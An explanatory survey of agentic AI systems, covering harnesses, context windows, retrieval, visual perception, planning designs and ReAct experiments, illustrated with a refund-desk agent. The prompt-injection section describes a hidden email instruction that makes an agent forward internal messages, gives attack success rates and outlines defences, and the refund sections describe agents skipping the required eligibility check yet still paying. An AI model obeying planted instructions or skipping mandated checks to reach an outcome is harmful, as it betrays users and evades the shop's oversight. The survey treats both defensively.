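# Agentic AI systems: how they perceive, reason, plan, act and reflect, and what autonomy requires in explanation, data quality and monitoring

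## What makes an AI system an agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. The language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, chooses an action such as a search or a payment. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. Companies sell agents that write software, operate web browsers and compile research reports. "Agentic AI" is the common name for such systems, although researchers disagree about what the term covers.

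The same language model can also serve as a chat model, which answers a message and leaves any further action to a person. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how people first used chat models as consultants for code. They pasted in a fragment, read the suggestion and decided what to do with it. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code instead goes through the whole project, edits several files, runs the program and adapts to the results.

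In older systems the programmer decided each next step, but in newer ones the model does, within limits that the surrounding software sets. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". By this definition, a program that always runs the same steps in the same order is not an agent, even if one of the steps calls a language model.

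An agent can also change things outside the conversation. A chat model can do damage too, but only through a person who follows its bad advice. Bent sets a minimum requirement that the system alter its surroundings in a lasting way that others can observe, which rules out basic chatbots. Bent also requires the system to pursue a goal through several planned steps and to keep track of the state of its surroundings.

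A chat model stops once it has answered a message, but an agent keeps working until it reaches the goal, gives up or runs into a limit. That may take a few steps at a help desk and a great many in a software project. When a chat model fails, it gives a bad answer, which the reader can inspect. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's success or failure as a property of the whole sequence of steps. An agent fails if it takes one ruinous action among twenty sound ones, or if it breaks the rules to reach a correct result.

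Agency does not depend on how powerful the model is. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, point out that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model becomes highly agentic once it runs in a loop with permission to write to a database. Some cases are still hard to classify. A chat product that runs one web search before it answers has a very short loop, and Bent accordingly treats everything above the minimum as a matter of degree.

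### Model, harness and environment

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sums up how to build an agent from a large language model (LLM) in an equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input, executes the actions the model requests and enforces limits. The agent's environment is everything it can read or change, such as files, websites, databases and people.

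The model touches none of that directly. At each step the harness gives it a context, meaning all the text and images that it has to go on for that step. To act, the model writes a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, for instance an order number. The harness runs the tool and returns an observation, which is whatever comes back from the environment. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, stress that a proposed action is not yet an executed one, because the harness may check the request, reject it or hold it until a person approves. They divide the harness into six parts:

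- an observation interface, which turns raw signals into something that the model can use
- a context manager, which selects what the model sees
- a control loop, which decides when to continue, retry or stop
- an action interface, which turns the model's output into operations
- a store for state and results
- a layer for verification and governance, which covers tests, permissions and spending limits

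A full run of an agent is a trajectory. Chaduvula and colleagues write it as

τ = (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, ..., sT)

where st is the agent's internal state at step t, at the action that it takes and ot the observation that it receives. In the simplest harness the internal state is just the context, and each new state consists of the old one with the latest action and observation added at the end. The agent's state is not the state of the world, though. If a colleague cancels an order halfway through the run, the environment changes and s does not, until some observation brings the news. The recorded log of a trajectory is a trace, and a trace may leave things out.

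### A refund desk

An online shop's agent for refund requests illustrates the notation. The example is adapted from a testbed that Mohammadi (2026) built in *trajectory-judge* to study how well automatic judges find errors in agents' work. The agent has seven tools, which let it identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for an item, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate to a human colleague and reply to the customer. A written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer first, confirm eligibility before moving any money, refund exactly the authorised amount, and claim nothing in the reply that the observations do not support.

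Suppose that a customer wants a refund on an order of €120. A correct run could go like this:

| t | Action (at) | Observation (ot) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identify the customer by email address | Customer record |
| 1 | Look up the order | €120, nine days old, same customer |
| 2 | Read the policy for the item | 30-day window, 10% restocking fee |
| 3 | Check eligibility | Eligible, maximum refund €108 |
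| 4 | Refund €108 | Payment succeeded |
| 5 | Reply to the customer | Message sent |

The starting state s0 holds the procedure, a description of the seven tools and the request. The run ends in s6, after six actions.

People often split this work into perceiving, reasoning, planning, acting and reflecting. Suppose the agent has just read the policy. It perceives the order total, the purchase date and the item's terms through its context. It reasons that nine days is within the thirty-day limit and that the fee applies, so the customer is due €108 rather than €120. It plans to confirm eligibility, pay and reply. (If the purchase were six weeks old, it would plan to escalate.) It acts by writing a tool call for the eligibility check, which the harness executes. When the result comes back, it reflects by comparing the authorised amount with its own calculation, and keeps the plan because they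 match. The cycle then starts again for the payment.

Mohammadi's desk handles six kinds of case. Two should end in a refund, either in full or less a fee. The other four should be escalated, because the refund window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the shop has already refunded it. The payment tool checks only that the order exists, that no refund has been issued, and that the amount is positive and no higher than the order total. An agent that skips the eligibility check can therefore still pay a refund that should have been escalated.

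When the refund is for the full price, such an agent gives the customer the right sum and the same reply as it would after a proper run. Mohammadi calls this a silent error, one in which the agent reaches the correct outcome by an incorrect process. Someone who reads only the request and the reply can't detect it, which is a good reason to define failure in terms of the trajectory.

### Five stages, one stream of text

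Mohammadi records each step of an agent's run as a thought, a tool call and an observation. Four of the five stages appear in the thought. In current models, reasoning, planning and reflection often occur in one stream of text, where the model can interpret the policy in one sentence, choose its next move in another and then question that choice. The five stages are therefore not five separate modules. Tools, however, run in separate software, which engineers can log, test and block independently of anything the model writes.

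Surveys disagree on which operations make up an agent's loop. *Agentic IoT* (2026), on agents in networks of sensors and devices, ends the loop with learning instead of reflection. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists only observing, thinking, acting and observing again. Guo and colleagues count maintaining state as a separate operation. They also find that operations and software components do not match one to one. Perception, for example, depends on both the component that formats observations and the one that selects which of them the model sees.

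The five stages are useful for sorting an agent's work and its errors. An agent handling a refund can overlook the restocking fee (perception), get the arithmetic wrong (reasoning), leave out a check (planning), pay the wrong order (action) or send a reply without comparing it with what happened (reflection). These errors need different fixes, even when they all begin in the same paragraph of model output.

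### Classical agents and the question of structure

The loop is much older than language models. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, traces it through the agent research of the 1990s, in which an agent is a system that receives percepts from its environment, decides, and acts on the environment to pursue its goals. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave a standard definition along these lines in 1995, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig built their textbook of artificial intelligence around the idea. Even a thermostat qualifies, because it senses the temperature, compares it with the set point and switches the heating. Botti's diagram of an agent has a box with a question mark between percepts and actions. The box can hold any technique that turns percepts into actions, most recently a language model. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) concludes from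 the same history that intelligence lies partly in the model and partly in the architecture (state, control flow and interfaces).

Some classical designs gave agents an explicit internal structure. A belief-desire-intention agent, for example, stores beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (goals it might pursue) and intentions (goals it has committed to). An agent handling refunds might have the belief that an order cost €120, the desire to settle the request within policy, and the intention to refund €108, which it keeps until it has paid or found that it cannot. Because each entry is explicit, an engineer can inspect it and try to prove that the program never pays unless it believes the order is eligible.

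Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that language-model agents lack this structure. They write that such agents typically have no explicit representations of their internal state and no mechanism of commitment, so an observer can only infer their intentions from their behaviour. For example, an agent asked to book flights to a conference may choose a return after the last session, but when asked again may choose one on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. A traditional agent that finds no suitable action turns to the user, which they consider less harmful than a bad booking that someone must later undo. They propose starting from a traditional agent and letting a language model fill in particular parts.

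The charge is fair when applied to the language model alone, but it goes too far when applied to whole agents. The harness that Guo and colleagues describe stores plans, checkpoints and records outside the model, and it can withhold an action until some condition holds. An engineer at the refund desk could have the harness save the authorised amount after a successful eligibility check and refuse any payment that differs from it. The saved amount would serve as a belief, and the refusal would be the kind of guarantee the Dignums ask for. Neither would depend on the model reasoning correctly. Mohammadi deliberately left out such a gate because blocking every procedural error would have left no silent errors to study.

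Commitment is harder to supply. A gate can stop a wrong payment, but it cannot make the model stick to the plan it wrote three steps earlier. In a belief-desire-intention program the intention drives the choice of action, whereas in most language-model agents a stored plan is just more text in the context, which the model may or may not follow. The Dignums' objection stands on this point. However, their remedy is fairly close to a model inside a strict harness, and they concede that the older designs' guarantees came with drawbacks. Engineers had to add all the intelligence by hand, and the agent could lack the knowledge to act in a situation they had not provided for.

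### One agent or several

Writers also disagree about terminology. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, use "AI agents" for single systems that use tools to carry out well-defined tasks, and "agentic AI" for several specialised agents that divide a goal among themselves and coordinate. Zhu and colleagues adopt this distinction. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) still draws it, describing an AI agent's work as a linear chain of tasks and agentic AI as a branching workflow of many agents. At least one European data-protection body also uses "agentic AI" in this narrow sense.

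Osmond and Jego think it is a technical mistake to reserve the term "agentic AI" for groups of agents, because a single model with tools and a goal already has everything that makes an agent risky. They worry that rules which define agentic AI too narrowly will fail to cover such systems. Botti objects that groups of interacting agents already have a suitable name, multi-agent systems, which has been in use for decades. The term is confusing enough that the Dignums criticize agentic AI for treating agency as a property of individuals and cite Sapkota and colleagues as an example, even though that paper distinguishes agentic AI by its use of multiple agents.

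The broad usage is better. Sapkota and colleagues list customer support among the applications of AI agents, so by their definitions a single model that can pay out a shop's money is not agentic AI, while a team of models that drafts a literature review is. Groups of agents have their own problems, such as errors that spread from one agent to the next, but a single model with a payment tool can also lose the shop's money by issuing refunds it shouldn't.

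## Perceiving: what the agent takes in and keeps track of

An agent perceives only what its harness puts in the context. The language model carries nothing over from one step to the next, so the harness has to assemble the whole input again every time. At the refund desk, just before the eligibility check, the context might contain the following:

| Part | Content | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The refund procedure | The shop |
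| Tool descriptions | What each of the seven tools does and which details it needs | The shop's engineers |
| Stored memory | A note that this customer prefers replies in German | The agent, in an earlier run |
| User's request | "I'd like my money back for these headphones" | The customer |
| Image | A photo of the opened box | The customer |
| Earlier steps | The model's reasoning and its three tool calls so far | The model |
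| Tool results | The customer record and the order | The shop's database |
| Retrieved document | The refund policy for the item | The shop |

The agent knows its tools only through their descriptions. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) note in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* that a model can start using a new tool simply because its description appears in the prompt. An incomplete description can therefore cause errors. If the payment tool's description doesn't say that amounts are in cents, the agent may well refund €1.08 instead of €108.

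An agent that operates a website through the screen also gets a new screenshot after each click. The model converts the image into numerical codes, which are added to the context with the text. The harness could often supply the page's underlying text instead. This would give the model the exact characters, so it wouldn't have to read them from an image, but would lose much of the layout.

### When a run outgrows the context

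Engineers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it accepts at once, commonly between 128,000 and a million. If the fixed parts take up F tokens and each step adds k more, the context holds F + kt tokens after t steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the example of a tool-heavy step that adds 2,000 tokens. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up 8,000 tokens, sixty such steps fill a window of 128,000. A refund takes six steps, but a software project can easily take more than sixty.

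The crudest remedy is truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest material regardless of its importance. In a naive harness, that includes the instructions, so designers usually protect the instructions and the request and delete from the middle instead. The refund agent might then lose the record showing that it verified the customer.

The harness can instead replace the older steps with a summary written by a model. A summary keeps the gist, but the model has to guess which details will matter later. For example, "Policy checked, item refundable" keeps the conclusion but omits the 10% restocking fee, and the agent can't tell from the new context that there was one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes a more selective version called Context-Folding, in which the agent branches off to do a subtask and then collapses the finished branch into a short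 summary.

Keeping notes in files avoids some of this. The agent can write "authorised refund: €108" to a file outside the context and read back the exact figure when it needs it. But it has to identify the figure as worth saving, and later check the file. A well-designed harness combines the methods by summarising old steps and keeping the originals on disk.

### How much of the window a model can use

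A model may accept far more text than it can use reliably. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest context at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a particular kind of work. A model might find a single fact among 128,000 tokens but fail, at a much shorter length, to make a code change that depends on several files. The same work summarises a 2025 test of nine models on understanding long code, in which performance degraded substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although the models' advertised context windows ranged from 128,000 to a million.

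More recent models show the same weakness. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, alongside two general-purpose language models. On one collection of long documents, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. The longer documents may also have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop. A second test partly avoided this problem by recording where the decisive sentence appeared in the text. All three models did worst when it was near the middle.

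*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* found much less damage. It gave a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose, and the model's arithmetic failure rate stayed within four percentage points. But the prose contained no digits, so little in it could be mistaken for part of the problem. A working agent's context, by contrast, is full of near-duplicates such as old order totals, superseded drafts and the output of failed commands.

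Task difficulty seems to matter at least as much as text length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) held its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in several ways. Leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did quite well on several of the easy versions, but their scores fell sharply on harder ones. Similarly, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that leading models score close to the maximum on RULER, the usual test of long-context use, but not on OOLONG-synth, which requires computing totals across many items scattered through a long document.

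Even so, the best agents now do substantial work in very long contexts. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new codebase that behaves the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, in runs that used up to a million tokens. The score doesn't isolate the effect of context length, since the agent can reopen a file or rerun its program whenever it has lost a detail.

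### Losing track of the environment

The environment can change during a run without any sign of it in the agent's context, as when a colleague cancels an order. An agent handling one order can easily reread the record just before paying, but an agent working on a large software project can't reread everything and has to judge what may have changed.

An agent can also lose track of information that is still in its context. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites research on web agents that succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task and less than 10% of the time when the same task came inside a longer history. The relevant information was still available, but the agents mostly lost track of the original goal and got stuck in loops, rather than failing to find a fact. Software agents in long conversations similarly reread files they had already processed, repeated tool calls that had failed,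 and wrote redundant summaries that crowded the context further. Chaduvula and colleagues treat such lapses in state tracking as a statistical predictor of failed runs.

A larger window would not have helped those web agents. A harness can do more by restating the goal and the current state at the end of each context, in a short block that ordinary software keeps up to date, such as "customer verified, order €120, nothing paid yet". This works for facts that the harness can check. It is harder for the model's own conclusions, such as "the tests fail because of the date format", which may be wrong.

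### Memory and retrieval

Sander and colleagues distinguish several places where an agent's knowledge can be stored. Some is in the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, which may include general facts about refunds but not this shop's current terms. Recent messages, tool calls and earlier reasoning are part of the context, and many researchers call them short-term or working memory. The rest is in external stores such as databases, company documents and notes from past runs, including any lessons the agent has written for itself. Only these external stores count as memory if the term means information that leaves the context and comes back later.

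Bringing an item back is easy when it has a key. The order number leads to exactly one order. A question in ordinary language has no key, so many systems use a similarity search. A separate model converts each stored document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and fetches the documents whose lists are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

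sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the customer's question, "Can I get my money back for opened headphones?", has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the shop's document store contains three documents.

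| Document | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy: "Get your money back for opened headphones within 60 days, no fee" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| 2026 policy: "Unsealed audio goods: 30-day window, 10% restocking fee" | (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | 0.86 |
| Delivery times for headphones | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

All four lists have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products. For the 2024 policy that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The outdated policy ranks first because its wording is closer to the customer's and the formula doesn't include dates. If the harness fetches only the best match, the agent reads that there is no fee and concludes that the customer is due €120. The eligibility check would return €108 and expose the mistake. An agent that skipped the check could pay the €120, because the payment tool would accept it.

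The search found similar text, as it was designed to do. The shop could attach a validity period to each document and exclude expired ones before ranking, or it could look up the policy by item number instead of searching. Whether the 2024 policy should still be in the document store is a question of data quality.

### Misreading images and screens

Models now read plain text very accurately, but they are much less dependable with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the models answered every question repeatedly.

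The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. These rates don't carry over to everyday images, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. The drop to 85.8% is the more useful result for agents, since an agent that works through a screen has to read many screenshots in a row correctly.

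Scores were much lower on another test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which gave six leading models 85 problems of 17 kinds, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short questions, ranging from reading text in images to visual tracking, and is designed to establish that people can solve them independently of how models perform. Models showed consistent weaknesses on these questions.

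Better tools can make up for some of this. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 includes a test on 100 problems with specialised charts, such as contour maps and candlestick charts. The model scored 42.6% with only the image and 86.2% when it could also crop the image and run code on it. Much of the weakness therefore lies in taking in a whole picture at once, and a harness that lets the agent zoom in removes a good part of it. If the shop's database can supply the order total as text, the agent has little reason to read it from a screenshot.

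### Taking found text as orders

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will process. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to.

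The attack is possible because everything in the context reaches the model as one sequence. The shop wrote the refund procedure and the customer wrote the request, and the harness can label each with its source. But the model's construction doesn't force it to treat the procedure as an order and the request as information. It learned to do this in training, and mostly does. If a customer writes in an attachment that a manager has waived the fee, that sentence looks much like one from the manager.

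Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on the security of agents. They explain that an injected instruction can change the agent's goal, and with it the plan and the choice of tools, so the harm may not appear until many actions later. About 66% of the papers dealt with attacks on what the agent perceives, and under 5% with weaknesses in how it acts. Hossain and colleagues consider this out of proportion to the real risks, and they have a point, since a misled agent does most of its damage through its tools.

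Developers have quickly made models more resistant to attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against successive Claude models. The figures come from The Decoder for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's system card for the others.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Very strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
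| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Screen control, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 5 (2026) | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 version | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 version | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |

The tests differ, so only the last two rows can be compared directly. On the benchmark those rows share, attacks on the most resistant model from another developer succeeded 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and the rate for most of the others was between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it controlled a screen, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero when it used other tools. Opus 4.6 had shown the same pattern, with no successful attacks in a coding environment.

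The low figures probably understate the models' vulnerability. Gray Swan built the benchmark from 1,804 attacks that people had devised against other models in public competitions, choosing attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions tend to do worse, because attackers tailor their attempts to those models. A determined attacker would also tailor attempts to Fable 5.1.

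Attackers also benefit from volume. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them, and at a success rate of 0.1%, one agent would be expected to obey. In an earlier post on browser agents, Anthropic called even a 1% success rate a "meaningful risk". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but also that OpenAI has conceded prompt injection may never be fully solved.

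Developers therefore don't rely on the model alone. Anthropic trains its models on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards them for refusing to comply. In many of its products, separate software inspects tool results for text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on them. Its coding agent also has a check that can block a dangerous tool call even if that inspection missed the injection behind it.

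## Reasoning and planning: choosing the next step

A language model turns its context into an action one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, software picks one according to those probabilities, and the model repeats the process with the longer text. The model writes tool calls in the same way. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy (it has nothing to do with the shop's refund policy) and write it as

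aₜ ~ π(a | sₜ; θ)

where aₜ and sₜ again stand for the agent's action and its state (here, the history of the run so far), and θ stands for the model's weights. The sign ~ means that the action is a random draw. After reading the refund terms, the agent might check eligibility with a probability of 97% and pay at once with a probability of 3%. Out of a thousand identical requests, about thirty would then skip the check.

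### Reasoning as computation

A model performs roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to name the refund immediately, it must get from an order of €120 and a fee of 10% to €108 in very few of these steps. It does better to write "10% of 120 is 12" first, because the following tokens can then build on the intermediate result. Researchers call such text a chain of thought. It lets the model spend more computation on hard problems than on easy ones, and leaves room to try an approach, notice a contradiction and start again. (Whether the text faithfully reflects what produced the answer is a separate question.)

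At first, people got models to reason this way through prompts, often by showing them a few worked examples. Developers now also train models to do it, with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose result a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests. The checker gives each attempt τ a reward R(τ), say 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected reward over trajectories:

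J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Suppose that two out of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the failed ones 0.25 below. In a simple version of the method, the training program moves the weights in the direction

Σ (R(τ) − 0.25) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

where the sum runs over all steps of all eight attempts. The term ∇ log π points towards weights that make a given step more likely. Training therefore pushes up the probability of every step in a successful attempt and pushes down the probability of every step in a failed one. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning.

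Rewarding only the outcome reinforces a mistake that happens to end well as much as a sound step. If the checker at the refund desk looked only at the amount paid, an agent that skipped the eligibility check on a full-price refund would receive the same reward as one that followed the procedure, so training would not discourage silent errors.

Expected reward can also help decide whether a task needs an agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares the best result possible from any interactive policy with the best possible from a single response. It calls the task agentic if the difference, as a share of the interactive result, exceeds a threshold. If the best agent settled 90% of refund requests correctly and the best single response settled 30%, that share would be (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or two thirds.

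### Reasoning and acting in turns

Many agents use some form of the loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. *ReAct*, short for "reasoning and acting", treats a thought as an extra kind of action that adds text to the context but doesn't change the environment or return an observation.

1. The model reads the context and writes a thought.
2. It writes a tool call.
3. The harness executes the call and adds the observation to the context.
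4. The loop starts again, unless the model has finished or the run has reached a limit.

Suppose that the customer's headphones turn out to be a clearance item, which the shop doesn't refund.

| t | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | I need to know who is asking | Identify the customer | Customer record |
| 1 | Now the order | Look up the order | €120, nine days old |
| 2 | The terms depend on the item | Read the refund policy | Clearance item, non-refundable |
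| 3 | I can't refund this, so a colleague must take over | Escalate | Case opened |
| 4 | I shouldn't promise any money | Reply to the customer | Message sent |

The agent needed no special procedure for replanning in this run because it committed to only one action at a time. But it also called the model for every action, each time with a longer context, and nothing required it to look beyond the next step.

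### Planning first, then executing

An agent can instead write the whole plan before it acts.

1. A planner, usually a language model, lists the steps and the conditions they depend on.
2. An executor carries out the next step.
3. The harness compares the observation with the conditions.
4. If they hold, the executor moves on. If they don't, the planner writes a new plan from the current state.

For the refund request, the plan might be to identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, pay the authorised amount and confirm the payment. The planner attaches a condition to the third step: the shop must refund the item. When the item turns out to be non-refundable, the condition fails, and the harness sends the planner the request, the completed steps and the new observation. The planner then replaces the remaining steps with escalating the case and telling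 the customer that a colleague will decide. If ordinary software executes the tool calls, the run takes three model calls, two to plan and one to word the reply, compared with five in the ReAct version.

An executor without such a check would have carried on. If the plan was to refund the order total less any fee, it might even have paid the €120, because the payment tool doesn't check eligibility. Even then, a check only catches problems that the planner foresaw. If the policy allowed refunds only as store credit, for example, the condition that the shop refunds the item would still be met, and the agent would pay out money. A ReAct agent would read the store credit rule before choosing its next action, so it might notice the problem. A planner that replanned after every step might notice it too, but it would then work like a ReAct agent with longer thoughts.

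Planning first helps protect against prompt injection. The agent makes its plan before it opens any attachment or web page, so an instruction hidden there can't add a step to that plan. The instruction can still corrupt the details that go into a step, and it can add steps if the agent replans after reading it.

### Searching over alternatives

A search compares several courses of action before settling on one.

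1. The model proposes b possible next steps.
2. A scorer, which may be a test program or another call to the model, rates where each one leads.
3. The harness keeps the w best and sets the others aside.
4. The search continues from those, up to d steps deep, and goes back to an earlier alternative if it reaches a dead end.

Three options at each of six steps make 3⁶ = 729 complete plans. Keeping only the two highest-rated partial plans after each step reduces the work to at most 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 proposals. This approach relies on accurate scoring, since one bad rating early on can eliminate the only plan that works.

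Trying things out also requires a way to undo them. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The New Science of Managing Agents* that engineers can rewind an agent, replay its run or copy it to explore alternatives, which no manager can do with a person. Rewinding the agent doesn't reverse payments from the shop's bank account, so a search that involves payments has to run in a simulation or in the model's reasoning.

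Lattimer and colleagues observed that agents working on research-level mathematics tend to settle on one line of reasoning and stay with it. They gave the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, 23 very hard problems under three arrangements. Independent agents solved 35% and a team of four solved 57%. A system that worked in phases, exploring alternatives and having a team check each promising answer, solved 78%. Each problem is worth more than four percentage points, but the phased system still solved about ten more problems than the independent agents.

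Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, had less success with small open models of up to 27 billion weights. They placed each model in a coding harness and told it to record its search in four files, one each for states still to explore, states visited, dead ends and candidate answers. For seven of the eight models that could run the harness properly, this method was no more accurate overall than an ordinary chain of thought; good records don't help much if the model can't tell which branches are promising.

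### Delegating to other agents

In the fourth design, a lead agent, or orchestrator, divides the work.

1. The lead splits the goal into parts.
2. It assigns each part to a subagent, which works in a context of its own.
3. The subagents return their results.
4. The lead checks and combines them, and assigns further work if something is missing.

A subagent starts with a nearly empty context, so a large project no longer has to fit into one window. But the lead and its subagents must compress what they know into messages, which Kim and colleagues call a coordination tax. These messages can omit details such as the restocking fee, just as summaries of old steps can.

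The table compares the four designs. The last row follows Kim and colleagues' compute estimate, in which each of n subagents takes k steps per round for r rounds.

| Design | Model calls | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One per action | Tasks where each result shapes the next step | Repeating failed steps, losing sight of the goal |
| Plan, then execute | One per plan, plus any that single steps need | Routine work | Surprises that no condition covers |
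| Search | Up to w × b × d proposals, plus scoring | Problems with dead ends and a cheap check | Bad scores, irreversible actions |
| Orchestrator | About r × n × k, plus the lead's own | Work that splits into separate parts | Information lost between agents |

Products often mix these designs. A lead agent may write a plan and hand its parts to subagents that each run a ReAct loop.

### The original ReAct experiments

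Yao and colleagues tested ReAct in 2022 on PaLM-540B, a Google model that had not been trained in the kind of reasoning described above. Each prompt contained one to six worked examples, and they compared ReAct with prompts that contained only the reasoning or only the actions. They used four benchmarks. HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and in Fever the model must judge whether a claim is true. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, and WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description.

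| Test | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| Fever | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld (best of six prompts) | – | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop | – | 30.1% | 40.0% |

ReAct beat acting alone on every test, and by a wide margin on the two that required long sequences of actions. Even its worst ALFWorld prompt, at 48%, did better than the best acting-only prompt. On HotpotQA, however, it scored lower than reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA answers to find out why. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct, which could look things up. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and a common one was repeating the same thoughts and actions. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it found no answer,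 falling back on a majority vote among 21 chains of thought.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains and attributes them to how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Even replacing words with synonyms hurt performance, and neither the alternation of thought and action nor the content of the thoughts explained the results. This is a serious objection to the 2022 experiments, but it matters less for current agents, whose models have learned to reason in training and usually need no worked examples.

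### When a team does better than one agent

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using models from 2025 and the same computing budget for each. On a financial analysis test, a team under an orchestrator scored 0.631 on average, 80.8% higher than the single agent's 0.349. On PlanCraft, a test of making objects in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent.

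Judging by the logs, the results may differ because the financial task was easier to divide among agents than the Minecraft task. In the financial task, subagents could investigate regulatory filings and news at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used its budget on messages. Teams also tended not to help when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The statistical model behind these patterns explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

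Questions that chain several facts together also seem to favour a single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team, using the same number of reasoning tokens for each. The single agents matched or beat the teams across three model families, except when their use of the context was badly impaired. Many reported advantages of teams may therefore come from extra computation.

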